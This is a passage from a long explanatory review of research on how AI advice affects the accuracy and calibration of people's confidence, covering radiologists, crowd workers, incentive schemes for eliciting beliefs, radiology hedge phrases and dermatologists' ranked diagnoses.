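The evidence for double-counting is stronger than the evidence that radiologists gave the AI too little weight. When the researchers recalibrated the radiologists' unaided probabilities before fitting the formula, the two weights were nearly equal, at 0.60 and 0.64. The version of the formula that ignores the overlap still fitted best of those compared, though all of them fitted worse than before. How much a person seems to neglect an AI therefore depends on whether her own probabilities are recalibrated first.

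Radiologists had some justification for giving the AI's probabilities less weight, because those probabilities may have been too high. They seem to have averaged about 31% in the one-reading design, roughly double the share of findings that the panel considered present. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or misunderstood what the AI's predictions meant.

The formula may not describe how people respond to AI in other tasks. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026, *Learning from an Unknown DGP*) collected 60,252 pairs of answers from 377 people who judged whether someone in a photograph was over 21, before and after seeing an AI's recommendation. People changed their answers most when the AI contradicted a belief they were nearly certain of, and less when they had been unsure. A log-odds formula predicts the reverse. For example, evidence that multiplies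 the odds by four raises a belief of 50% to 80%, but raises a belief of 5% only to 17%. Two other rules predicted the participants' answers better. However, the AI's recommendations were only "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21", and people may respond differently to a number.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend that hospitals mostly have radiologists work separately from the AI. For suspected cloudy lungs, they calculated that if misses are very harmful, radiologists should read about half of the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction, and the AI should decide the rest. Another option is to combine the radiologist's and the AI's answers with a formula, which produced the 88% figure. They caution that radiologists might change their answers strategically if they knew that software would adjust them.

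### Do better-calibrated people gain more?

About half of the radiologists (48%) did better with the AI than without it. Calibration might help explain who benefits, because deciding when to follow advice requires some idea of how likely you are to be wrong.

The idea comes from a study of online workers. Caplin, Deming and colleagues describe it in detail in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (2024), the working paper that preceded their 2026 article. In the study, 732 people looked at 160 photographs of faces and gave the probability that each person was over 21. Half of the people pictured were over 21. The researchers randomly assigned 493 participants to see an AI's probability for half of the photographs, while the others worked without AI. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was well calibrated, and told participants that it was more accurate than the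 average person.

The researchers measured ability as the share of photographs each participant got right without AI. They measured calibration as the gap between average confidence and accuracy on the same photographs, where a smaller gap is better. As with the quiz questions, this measure misses overconfidence on some photographs that is offset by underconfidence on others.

The AI raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from about 65%. This gain shrank by 2.2 points for each standard deviation increase in ability and grew by 1.4 points for each standard deviation improvement in calibration, holding ability constant. People with low ability and good calibration gained nearly ten points. Overconfident participants lost more on photographs where the AI was right, which is consistent with overruling it too often. Less confident participants lost more where the AI was wrong. Since about 80%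 of participants were overconfident, better calibration at equal ability mostly meant lower confidence.

Caplin and colleagues found that the AI reduced the spread in performance between stronger and weaker participants by 34%. They calculated that the reduction would be 61% if everyone were perfectly calibrated. This second figure is an extrapolation from the fitted relationship, as the researchers did not train anyone to be better calibrated. Training might not have the same effect as being well calibrated to begin with.

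In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Daniel Martin, one of the researchers, then looked for the same relationship among the radiologists, using 314,400 of their probabilities for 15 findings. To avoid the regression to the mean described above, he measured each radiologist's ability and calibration on all of their patients except the one whose result he was trying to explain.

Among equally calibrated radiologists, those who were one standard deviation more accurate gained, on average, 0.69 percentage points less from AI (p = 0.005). Among equally accurate radiologists, those who were one standard deviation better calibrated gained 0.49 points more (p = 0.026). Both relationships ran in the same direction in the photograph study. The calibration effect is about one more correct answer in 200, far smaller than among the online workers, but the radiologists' average gain was also only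 0.52 points.

Calibration on its own was not related to the gain from AI (−0.01 points, p = 0.96). It was related to the gain only among radiologists of similar accuracy, so a hospital could not use calibration alone to predict who would benefit.

The result is also fragile. Martin ran 15 checks, and the relationship with calibration was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level in nine of them:

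| Check | Extra gain per standard deviation (points) | p |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 0.49 | 0.026 |
| One-reading design only | 0.48 | 0.174 |
| Four-reading design only | 0.15 | 0.302 |
| One-reading and four-reading designs together | 0.39 | 0.132 |
| 140 radiologists from a list supplied with an earlier study | 0.34 | 0.246 |
| Equal weight for every radiologist | 0.50 | 0.054 |
| Only readings without clinical history | 0.64 | 0.063 |
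| Only readings with clinical history | 0.26 | 0.239 |
| Expected calibration error instead of the average gap | 0.36 | 0.238 |
| Overconfidence instead of the size of the gap | −0.34 | 0.121 |

(The last row is negative because more overconfident radiologists gained less.)

The relationship has the same direction in every check, and several checks used fewer radiologists or readings, which makes significance harder to reach. The two checks that replaced the measure of calibration are more worrying because they used all the data. Of the two replacements, expected calibration error is closer to what calibration usually means, and its relationship with the gain could easily be chance. The relationship between calibration and the gain was strongest in the two-reading design (0.81 points, p = 0.009), where the AI came with a second look at the X-ray. Perhaps well-calibrated radiologists make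 better use of a second look.

Accuracy is also a flawed measure of ability here, because most of the 15 findings are rare. Judged against the panel's verdicts, someone who called every finding absent would be right about 94% of the time, compared with 90% for the radiologists. A "less accurate" radiologist may therefore be one who reports more findings, and some of her gain from AI may come from reporting fewer. The photograph study avoided this problem by making both answers equally common. Together, the two studies make it plausible that the relationship holds for experts, but they don't establish it.

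### Paying for accuracy

Agarwal and colleagues paid teleradiology companies between $7.50 and $13 per patient, and the companies paid the radiologists. In the one-reading and two-reading designs, the researchers also offered some radiologists, chosen at random, a chance to win $120 for accuracy. They used the binarized scoring rule, a proper scoring rule that pays out as a lottery, in which a radiologist wins if a random number is larger than her Brier score. Because the prize is fixed, she does best by answering honestly, even if she dislikes risk.

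The bonus offer made no detectable difference to accuracy. In readings without AI or history, the average gap was the same to three decimal places with and without the bonus. The margin of error was about 0.02 either way, so the bonus could have reduced the gap by a tenth without the researchers detecting it. They didn't separately report its effect on calibration.

The incentive was weak, though. The researchers set the rule so that about 30% of participants in a pilot would win. If they drew the random number uniformly, a radiologist with a 30% chance of winning who reduced her squared error by a tenth would have raised her chance to 37%. That would have added about $8 to her expected winnings for nearly three hours of reading.

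The instructions also described a slightly different target, under which radiologists would win if their answers were close to the average response of an independent group of radiologists. A radiologist who is sure that the panel's average for a finding is 60% should answer 60% to match that average, but 100% to match the panel's verdict. Radiologists with the bonus moved further towards the AI's predictions (0.054 compared with 0.033), which is a sensible way to guess what other readers think. But a joint test of the bonus's effects on this measure was not significant.

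The economists Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, found a more basic problem with the same payment rule. Telling people about the rule's incentives made them report their beliefs less truthfully. When people only had to choose among the payoffs the rule offers, most did not choose the one that theory predicts. The false reports were biased towards the centre of the scale, so someone who believed 90% might say 75%.

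In an earlier version of the study, *Belief Elicitation* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2020), more than 40% of reports were false when the incentives were transparent, and only 15% of participants consistently told the truth. People were most truthful when the experimenters withheld the numbers behind the incentives. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024) reviews such experiments and concludes that the incentives in the most popular elicitation methods discourage honest reports.

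This bias can mislead anyone who uses calibration to test a payment scheme. If annotators are overconfident, a rule that confuses them into answering closer to 50% will make them look better calibrated, even though their answers are less honest.

Caplin and colleagues followed the advice to withhold details, telling participants little about the rule except that truthful answers gave the best chance of a bonus. The radiologists' instructions were similar, with the full rule available to those who wanted it. This approach seems a sensible default for a designer who has to pay for accuracy, but payment may do little to improve the accuracy of experts who already do their best. Agarwal and colleagues found that the Vietnamese radiologists in the four-reading design, who received no payment, performed about as well as the others.

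### Old X-rays and a panel's opinion

The participants appear to have taken the task seriously. On the two broad findings, they disagreed with the panel about 19% of the time, the same rate as the radiologists who had originally reported the X-rays. But this comparison covers only yes/no verdicts, and the researchers used language software to extract the original radiologists' verdicts from their written reports. Those radiologists had not given probabilities on a slider, so nobody knows whether their confidence at work was better or worse calibrated than the participants' confidence in the study.

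None of the answers affected a patient. At work, a radiologist may raise her probabilities or recommend more follow-up to protect herself from a lawsuit over a missed tumour. The participants also had little time to get to know the AI. Those in the largest group saw its predictions for only 30 patients, apart from the 50 examples. In the second year, the hospital radiologists who used an AI to detect lung clots were still changing how often they overruled it.

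The scoring depends heavily on the choice of experts. For about three in ten of the broad findings, the five specialists' average was not statistically distinguishable from 50%, but the study counted each as present or absent. Participants gave these findings an average probability of 23%, which looks too high compared with the 15% the panel found present. If a finding counts as present whenever the panel's average is above 30%, about 21% are present and most of the apparent overestimation disappears.

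The researchers also used the pooled opinion of the other participants as the reference standard. By that standard, the AI beat only 43% to 48% of the radiologists, rather than 78%. Showing radiologists its predictions still did not improve their average performance, and made it significantly worse when the pooled opinions came from the X-ray alone. The pooled opinions came from readings without AI, so moving towards the AI's predictions could count against a radiologist. The specialists and participants disagreed most about whether a patient's X-ray was abnormal. The specialists considered 19% of patients abnormal, while the participants' pooled opinion was 51%. A radiologist who said 50% for every patient would therefore look calibrated by the participants' standard but badly wrong by the specialists'.

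## What an AI's displayed confidence does to a person's own

Suppose a radiologist uses an AI that usually displays about 80% confidence, and she says she is 80% sure of her own reading. Her number may partly reflect the AI's. If so, a system that combines the two numbers would treat the AI's confidence as if a second reader had confirmed it.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, tested whether an AI's displayed confidence affects people's own. They had 270 American crowd workers predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year from eight facts, such as age, occupation and weekly hours. The workers made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI and 40 alone again, stating their confidence each time. The AI was right on 80% of its cases and its average confidence was 80.4%, so it was nearly well calibrated. Without its help, the workers were right about 64% of the time.

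The workers' self-confidence moved towards the AI's 80.4% while they worked with it, and afterwards stayed closer to that level than it had been at the start. They stated their confidence in each case before they saw the AI's answer, so they can't have copied its number for that case and must have picked up a general level from earlier ones. The half of the workers who learned after every case whether they had been right drifted less, and by the last stage their confidence was no longer detectably closer to the AI's than at the start.

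The study had no group that worked without an AI throughout, so something other than the AI's displayed confidence could have changed the workers' own. In the middle stage, 245 of the 270 workers were less confident than the AI, so anything that raised confidence, including practice, would have brought most of them closer to it. Li and colleagues point out that some workers who began above the AI's level became less confident, but regression to the mean could explain that too. A later experiment with blood cells was a better test because it showed different people different levels of AI confidence.

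Whether moving towards the AI's confidence improves a person's calibration depends on where they start. During the collaboration, 201 workers were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards it took them further from their own accuracy. Another 25 were overconfident and more confident than the AI, so they stood to benefit. The other 44 were underconfident, so a small move up would help them and a large one would overshoot. The reported correlations fit this account, but arithmetic almost guarantees that once accuracy is held fixed. The relationship between workers' confidence and accuracy is more informative. Before they used the AI, more confident workers were slightly more accurate (a correlation of 0.17), but during and after the collaboration the correlation was indistinguishable from zero (0.06 and 0.03). A well-calibrated AI may therefore make its users' confidence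 less useful for deciding whom to believe, although their confidence wasn't very useful here to begin with.

### Calibrating people before they use the AI

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, used the same income task to test three ways of improving people's confidence judgments. In one of their studies, 241 people made 20 predictions without an AI. Before giving their confidence, one group had to name facts that favoured the opposite answer and the most likely reason they could be wrong. A second group bet up to ten coins on each prediction. A third group first practised on 20 extra cases, learned after each one whether their confidence had matched the result, and then saw their own calibration curves. A comparison group made the predictions without any of these methods.

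All three methods raised accuracy. Considering the opposite and practising with feedback also reduced expected calibration error, while betting did not. People found considering the opposite more demanding and complicated than the other methods. The comparison group had the worst calibration, but its members were more satisfied that their confidence was appropriate than people in the two groups whose calibration improved.

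Ma and colleagues suspect that losing coins did not motivate people enough. The bets also rewarded people for acting as though they were certain, like the employer's absolute penalty in the first section. A winning bet paid one coin for each coin staked, so a person who was 55% sure would gain an average of 0.1 coins per coin staked, and a person who was 95% sure would gain 0.9. Both would do best on average by staking all ten coins.

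The researchers then gave 57 people the practice with feedback and 60 people none, before both groups made predictions with an AI that was right 75% of the time. When people given the practice disagreed with the AI, they more often followed whichever of the two was more confident. They made fewer mistakes than the other group when the AI was right, but no fewer when it was wrong. They also made more mistakes when the AI had high confidence in a wrong prediction or low confidence in a right one.

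Their final accuracy was higher than the other group's and higher than the AI's. But they were already right 78% of the time before seeing the AI's advice, which added no significant gain. The practice had given them 20 more cases with answers, so they may mostly have learned the task, like the Dutch interns who became better calibrated by getting better at reading X-rays. Ma and colleagues also consider better unaided accuracy one cause of the improvement.

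### Confidence from explanations and chatbots

An AI can raise a person's confidence without displaying any number. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 people visual puzzles in which they had to find the missing panel of a pattern. They answered alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing its explanation, which was either a written rationale or a heat map. After they saw the AI's answer, their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8%, but their confidence, on a five-point scale, went from 3.66 to 3.61. After they saw the explanation, their confidence rose to 3.81, although their accuracy was slightly lower, at 48.8%. The rise in confidence is small, and some of it might have come from looking at the same puzzle a third time, since everyone saw the explanation last.

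Explanations can also inform people. In the same paper, 80 people answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI was right on 60% of them. People who saw only the AI's answers were right 48.5% of the time, while those who also read a language model's explanations were right 72.5% of the time. Written reasoning may be easier to check in a verbal problem than in a visual one.

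Other work on language models gives a mixed picture:

- *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) summarises experiments by Fernandes and colleagues in which such help raised people's LSAT scores by about three points, while they overestimated their scores by about four. This concerns a person's total score, and people's errors about totals can differ from their errors about single answers.
- *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found that confidence tracked the quality of the answer among people who declined the AI's advice, but not among those who relied on it. People chose for themselves whether to take the advice, so the two groups may have differed from the start.
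- *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) points the other way. Novices with a language model were more confident than novices without one, and also better calibrated, because their accuracy had risen too. Both groups were still badly overconfident. When they claimed to be 100% sure, their accuracy averaged about 45% with the model and 35% without it.

The tool's design also seems to matter. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared several ways of learning with a language model among 85 people. People judged their own understanding most accurately with a design built on "future-self explanations", though it took more mental effort. They learned the most from guided hints. A designer may therefore have to choose between helping people learn more and helping them judge their understanding more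 accurately.

### One classifier, three displays

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* varied the AI's confidence at random, which Li and colleagues did not do. Three hundred novices studied 40 labelled blood cells, then judged 100 more and learned the right answer after each. Next they judged another 100, and after each judgement they saw the prediction of an image classifier that was right about 94% of the time. Finally, they judged cells without feedback or AI.

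The researchers assigned 100 people to each of three displays of the same classifier. It had been trained on annotators' corrected probabilities, so its own probabilities were cautious, more like a person's than those of a machine that is nearly always right. One group saw these probabilities unchanged. Another saw them after recalibration, when more than 80% of them were at most 10% or at least 90%. The third saw only the label "blast" or "non-blast". The three displays gave each cell the same classification.

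| Display | Calibration error before the AI | Calibration error after | α before | α after | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious probabilities | 0.063 | 0.041 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 70% | 74% |
| Well-calibrated probabilities | 0.062 | about the same | 0.28 | about the same | 69% | 72% |
| Categories only | 0.067 | about the same | 0.29 | 0.33 | 67% | 70% |

Only the cautious display improved people's later calibration. In that group, α moved towards 1, the value for someone who is neither too extreme nor too timid. But at 0.55, a novice's stated 95% still corresponded to an actual probability of only about 83%. By Murphy's formula, their Brier score afterwards was about 0.22, somewhat better than they would have scored by always answering 50%.

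The well-calibrated display probably failed because it showed more confidence than the novices' own accuracy justified. A well-calibrated classifier that is right 94% of the time has to show near-certainty about most cells. The novices were right about 70% of the time, yet almost half of their answers were already at 10% or below, or at 90% or above. Seeing near-certainty from the AI gave them no reason to change. The cautious display happened to show roughly the right level of doubt for them, and the share of extreme answers in that group fell below 40%.

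### More cautious, or better at spotting hard cells?

Calibration can improve in two ways. Suppose a novice says 90% for every cell she takes to be a blast, and is right about 70% of them. She could say 70% for all of them instead. Or she could learn to tell the easy half, where she is right 90% of the time, from the hard half, where she is right 50% of the time, and give those numbers as her confidence. Both sets of answers are calibrated, but the second is more useful. A hospital that acts only on probabilities above 80% could act on the easy half, but it could act on none of the cells if she said 70% for all of them.

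To tell the two apart, the researchers recalibrated each person's answers from before and after the AI. Recalibration turns the novice's 90% into 70% and leaves a calibrated 70% unchanged, so added caution alone makes no difference to the comparison. If she has learned which cells are hard, her recalibrated answers will still average 70% but will be more spread out. Statisticians call answers spread out in this way "Blackwell more informative", after David Blackwell, who showed in 1951 that they are at least as good for any decision as the earlier ones.

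After people saw the AI's output, their recalibrated answers were very slightly more spread out, by about the same amount in all three groups. The group that saw only categories had no information about which cells were uncertain, so this small change probably comes from the few points of accuracy that everyone gained. The classifier's own recalibrated probabilities were far more spread out than anyone's. The researchers conclude that people adopted the AI's general level of certainty without learning which cells warranted it.

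This seems the most likely reading, but the evidence isn't decisive. The researchers compared the spreads by eye on a graph, an analysis they had not preregistered. Their preregistered measure, resolution, rose by 0.010 in the cautious group. That was 0.008 more than in the group with well-calibrated probabilities, with a plausible range from −0.001 to 0.017 for the difference. The novices started at about 0.058, so a worthwhile gain in telling cells apart remains possible.

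If people learned only to be less sure, this approach has the same weakness as earlier calibration training. A cautious display might well make the laboratory professionals, who were far more accurate on similar cells, underconfident. Nobody has tested the display on these professionals or checked whether the novices' improvement lasted beyond the session.

The paper also mentions 2022 work by Vodrahalli and colleagues, in which people made more accurate decisions when an AI's confidence was exaggerated. A display that improves one decision may therefore teach people the wrong lesson for later ones. To avoid misleading people about the AI, the researchers would keep its calibrated probability available and label any altered version as a teaching aid.

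### Fitting the AI's number to the person

A related argument concerns decisions made with the AI present. It comes from *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023), by Nina Corvelo Benz and Manuel Gomez Rodriguez, who showed that a calibrated AI can mislead a perfectly sensible user. Take four equally large groups of patients:

| The doctor's own view | The AI shows | Patients who have the disease |
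|---|---|---|
| Probably not | 40% | 25% |
| Unsure | 40% | 55% |
| Unsure | 60% | 45% |
| Probably | 60% | 75% |

The AI is calibrated, because 40% of the patients it marks 40% have the disease, and 60% of those it marks 60% do. But among the patients the doctor is unsure about, those marked 40% are more likely to have the disease than those marked 60%. If she follows the AI in these cases, treating at 60% and not at 40%, she will be right 45% of the time, which is less often than if she tossed a coin.

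The AI's confidence is aligned with the doctor's if the disease never becomes less common when her confidence and the AI's both stay the same or rise. One way to achieve this is multicalibration, which here means correcting the AI's numbers separately for each level of the doctor's confidence. When she was unsure, the AI would then show 55% where it used to show 40%, and 45% where it used to show 60%. For this correction, the software needs her confidence level before it shows her anything.

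The 2023 paper compared four existing tasks and found that people made better decisions where the AI's confidence was aligned with theirs. Because the tasks also differed in other ways, *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) used a card game to control the alignment. The 703 participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They then saw a perfectly calibrated AI probability and could change their guess. The researchers varied the alignment by skewing which cards people saw. When their first guess was not the best one available, participants in the two better-aligned groups ended on the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the worst-aligned group.

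However, the skewing also changed the quality of people's own evidence. In the worst-aligned group, the visible cards contained too few reds whenever the pile held more reds than the AI's probability implied, and too many when it held fewer, so these people had misleading cards as well as the worst alignment with the AI. A fourth group gives a cleaner test because its members saw cards skewed in the same way but received AI probabilities corrected for each level of confidence. The correction, fitted on 302 other players, cut the largest alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12 and improved final guesses by about two percentage points. The researchers expect a finer correction to help more, but it would need still more data.

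Alignment may also make it easier to learn when to trust an AI. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, prove that, with perfect alignment, the best policy applies one cut-off to the AI's confidence at each level of the person's own confidence. With four levels of human confidence and 13 possible AI confidence values, a learner has to find four cut-offs instead of the right decision for 52 combinations. In replays of data from the card game and four earlier tasks, algorithms that assumed this structure learned faster on all but one task. The exception was predicting income from census data, where the outcome did not reliably become more common as the AI's confidence rose. The learners were algorithms, so how much faster people would learn is unknown.

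People can do some of the fitting themselves. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 people to judge from an AI's confidence alone whether its answer was right, and told them the result each time. Within 50 attempts, their accuracy rose from 55% to 87% with an overconfident AI and from 62% to 88% with an underconfident one. With a third AI, which was right more often when it was less confident, people reached only 69%, and 44% of them failed to learn the pattern. The unsure doctor in the table faces the same reversal in only some of her cases, which presumably makes it even harder to notice. She may also never learn which patients were ill.

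If Li and colleagues are right about drift, the correction may also become inaccurate. The researchers fitted it to what a person's "70%" meant then, and that meaning may change once she has worked with the AI for a while.

### Asking before or after the AI answers

The evidence on drift, confidence training, cautious displays and fitted AI confidence comes entirely from lay people, mostly doing simple tasks online. Experts have had years to learn how often they are right, so a few dozen AI predictions may affect their confidence less. There is some evidence from experts on the order of questions.

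Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 findings each. Eleven saw the AI's predictions straight away. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis first and could then revise it. When the AI flagged a finding, the radiologists who saw its predictions straight away reported that finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for the others, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. They agreed with the AI more often than the others did, whether it was right or wrong. On the more clear-cut findings, when the AI was right, they were right 96% of the time and the others 94%. When it was wrong, they were right 62% of the time and the others 66%. Their overall accuracy was 91%, compared with 90% for the others and 94% for the AI alone.

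Answering first had drawbacks. The eight radiologists who did so changed only about 5% of the answers on which they and the AI had disagreed, so they made little use of a tool that was better than they were. They also found it less useful than the other group did, and were less inclined to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with it. Answering first did not seem to take longer, as both groups averaged a little over three minutes per X-ray, but with so few people, even a difference of a minute could have gone unnoticed.

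Studies with lay people have found mixed results on whether answering first helps. Fogliato and colleagues cite one in which it slightly improved predictions, another in which it made no difference, and a third in which it reduced reliance on wrong advice. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries swayed shoppers' ratings of products more when they came before other customers' reviews than after. The reviews had the same influence in either position.

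Answering before seeing the AI's estimate doesn't make a person's final answer independent either. The pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) had recorded their own estimates separately, but still moved towards the AI's when they saw it, whether or not this improved their estimate. They gave their own estimate only slightly more weight than the AI's. The AI's influence seemed stronger under time pressure.

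In a system that uses people's confidence, asking them first is useful mainly because it preserves an answer the AI has not influenced on that case. Multicalibration and the combining formulas both require such an answer. If software combines the answers, it also matters less that people seldom revise theirs. But the crowd workers in the income experiment always answered first, and their confidence still seems to have drifted. A hospital that wants to know how sure its radiologists are without the AI's influence should measure their calibration before they start using the AI, and again later on new cases with known answers.

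## Radiologists' phrases, dermatologists' ranked diagnoses and disagreement among experts

Asking radiologists for a probability before they see an AI's answer adds a step to every reading, but many experts already record their doubt. Radiologists write "possible pneumonia" or "likely pneumonia", dermatologists rank several diagnoses, and a hospital that gets two opinions on a scan can see whether they match. A system could use these records with little extra work from the experts, if its designers can interpret them.

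A radiologist's choice of words affects patients. A doctor who reads "possible" pneumonia might order a CT scan to check, while one who reads "likely" pneumonia might start antibiotics straight away (Zewe, *New method assesses and improves the reliability of radiologists' diagnostic reports*).

### What "possibly" means

The simplest approach is to give each phrase a number, as researchers did with "probably" in the bird descriptions. In *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024) objected that people use each phrase for a range of probabilities, and that the range varies from person to person. They drew on a survey that asked radiologists what common report phrases convey. The readings of "possibly" listed in the paper include 10–25% (chosen by 17.6% of radiologists), 25–75% (16.9%), 5% or less (4.9%) and 75–90% (0.7%), so the word could lead one reader to dismiss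 a finding that another would expect.

The researchers, most of them at MIT and Harvard Medical School, therefore represented each phrase by a curve over probabilities from 0 to 100%. The curve for "consistent with" lies mostly above 90%, while the one for "may represent" is a broad hump around 50%.

One of the paper's examples gives "maybe" a curve of height 6p(1 − p) at probability p. About 10% of the area under it lies below 20%, 25% between 20% and 40%, 30% between 40% and 60%, and the rest mirrors the lower half. An ordinary calibration curve puts each answer in one group. Here, a report that says "maybe" counts as 0.10 of an answer in the lowest group, 0.25 of an answer in the next, and so on. Within each group, the researchers compare the average probability with the weighted share of patients who had the finding. (They used 100 narrow groups instead of five.)

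They applied this to 2,662 pairs of chest X-ray and CT reports written at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston between January and September 2023. They used the CT report as the reference standard because a CT scan shows more detail. A language model extracted the findings and phrases from both, somewhat less accurately from the CT reports. CT reports contain hedges too, so they counted a hedged CT finding as partly present, according to how much of the phrase's curve lay above 50%.

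Findings were present more often than words like "possibly" suggested, and less often than "likely" suggested. Radiologists were generally underconfident about atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and overconfident about infection. They also differed from one another in calibration and in vocabulary, with one favouring "may" and another "likely".

The method may cause some of the apparent over-extremity. Suppose a radiologist writes "maybe" for 100 patients and 50 of them have the finding, which is as good as that word allows. The method spreads these patients over all five groups, and half of those in each group have the finding. She therefore seems to have said 13% in the lowest group and 87% in the highest, when the right answer in both was 50%. Her calibration error comes to about 0.19. The spreading makes everyone's results look more extreme, so the general pattern is weaker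 evidence than the contrast between atelectasis and infection.

A CT scan can show small areas of collapsed lung that an X-ray misses, so "no atelectasis" may be a correct reading of the X-ray even when the patient has atelectasis. The data also cover only patients who had both an X-ray and a CT scan, who were probably sicker or harder to diagnose than most.

### Suggesting a different word

Recalibration can turn a stated 90% into 70%, but there may be no phrase that means 70%. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for replacements among the phrases radiologists already use. For each pair of phrases, their method calculates how much the calibration error would change if the radiologist wrote one instead of the other. It then selects the replacements that reduce the error most while roughly preserving how often she uses each phrase. They call the result a calibration map.

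A map can recommend changing "likely" to "maybe" 30% of the time, which is useless advice to someone who doesn't know which 30%. The researchers chose settings that mostly avoid such splits. For oedema, or fluid in the lungs, the map recommended "may" in place of both "present" and "likely". For atelectasis, it recommended "may" in place of "absent". (A figure caption in the paper has "present" here, but that change would make underconfidence worse.)

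The researchers fitted the maps on half of the reports and tested them on the other half, where calibration error and Brier scores improved. But they only rewrote old reports, and did not test whether radiologists would accept the advice or could follow it while dictating.

Like any recalibration, the maps can't add resolution, and merging "present" and "likely" into "may" removes some, because the doctor reading the report can no longer tell the radiologist's surest cases from her guesses. The right replacement also depends on the finding, so a hospital would need a separate map for each finding, and perhaps for each radiologist.

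*Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025) describes a method that needs fewer numbers. The method ranks phrases by comparing them in pairs, then sets the scale using the probabilities two radiologists gave for "less likely" and "most likely" in ten example sentences. People may find it easier to say which of two phrases sounds more certain than to give either one a percentage. However, every probability on the scale depends on how two radiologists interpreted two phrases.

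### From ranked lists to plausible truths

A dermatologist who can't settle on one diagnosis writes a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could explain what she sees. *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases* (2019) describes a Google AI system that researchers scored against dermatologists' combined lists. The dermatologists also gave confidence values, but these weren't comparable between people, so later work on the data kept only each dermatologist's ranking of the conditions.

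Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, re-examined this way of scoring. One of their cases shows the problem. Six dermatologists looked at the same skin growth and gave these lists:

| Dermatologist | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pyogenic granuloma | Haemangioma | Melanoma |
| 2 | Angiokeratoma | Atypical mole | – |
| 3 | Haemangioma | Ordinary mole, melanoma or bruising | – |
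| 4 | Haemangioma, melanoma or skin tag | – | – |
| 5 | Melanoma | – | – |
| 6 | Haemangioma | Melanoma | Ordinary mole |

The usual rule gives a diagnosis one point for each first-place ranking, half a point for each second and a third of a point for each third. If tied diagnoses all get the full points for their place, haemangioma scores 3.5 and melanoma 3.33. The answer key then lists haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, and an AI that answers "melanoma" is marked wrong.

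Stutz and colleagues replaced the single answer with many possible ones. In one of their two statistical models, each condition has an unknown plausibility, and a dermatologist writes her list by drawing conditions one at a time in proportion to their plausibility, without repeats. If haemangioma has a plausibility of 40% and melanoma 30%, the chance that a list begins with haemangioma and then melanoma is:

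0.4 × 0.3 / (1 − 0.4) = 20%

The program infers which sets of plausibilities could have produced the lists, and draws 1,000 of these sets. In the example, some draws put haemangioma first and others melanoma. A reliability setting controls how much the draws differ. With complete trust in the dermatologists, all the draws give the same answer.

To score an AI, the researchers checked how often its three suggestions included the top condition in a draw. Two AIs suggested haemangioma for this growth, so both would have been right under the old key. The one that also suggested melanoma was right in every draw, and the other was right in only 70% of them. Under the researchers' second statistical model, these figures were 99% and 52%.

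The top diagnosis was seriously uncertain in at least a quarter of the cases. By comparison, when the researchers applied a similar method to the vote counts for the 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, they found noticeable doubt in only 178. At a medium level of trust in the dermatologists, an AI's accuracy over the whole skin dataset varied by up to four percentage points between the best and worst draws. When the AI's two or three suggestions had to match the two or three most plausible conditions exactly, accuracy fell sharply and the ranking of the four AIs changed.

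Nobody knows the right level of trust, so the four points are more an illustration than a margin of error. The model also assumes that dermatologists err independently, so it would overstate the certainty of a diagnosis that they all got wrong for the same reason.

Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, use a simpler method to preserve experts' uncertainty. A majority vote treats an image that six of ten experts call positive the same as one that all ten call positive. The researchers instead count the first image as 0.6 of a positive case and 0.4 of a negative one. This changed which of four networks ranked first for several chest X-ray findings, and the rankings were more stable when the researchers resampled the annotations.

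A ranked list doesn't show how much more likely a dermatologist thinks one diagnosis is than the next. A dermatologist who is 95% sure of haemangioma and gives melanoma 5% writes the same list as one who is split 55% to 45%. The length of the list may give some indication. In the 78 cases in *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026), dermatologists gave one diagnosis 31% of the time, two 42% of the time and three 26% of the time. But a short list can reflect either certainty or a habit of writing short lists. Researchers can't tell these apart because the public data don't link each list to the dermatologist who wrote it, though an anonymous number for each dermatologist would have been enough.

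### Training networks on experts' votes

Experts who each give one firm answer can still reveal doubt by disagreeing. Khalin, Zaychenkova and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling*, used such disagreement to predict which of an AI's answers a person should check. Their method has three steps:

1. Train several networks on ordinary labels. The more their probabilities for a case differ, the less the networks know about such cases.
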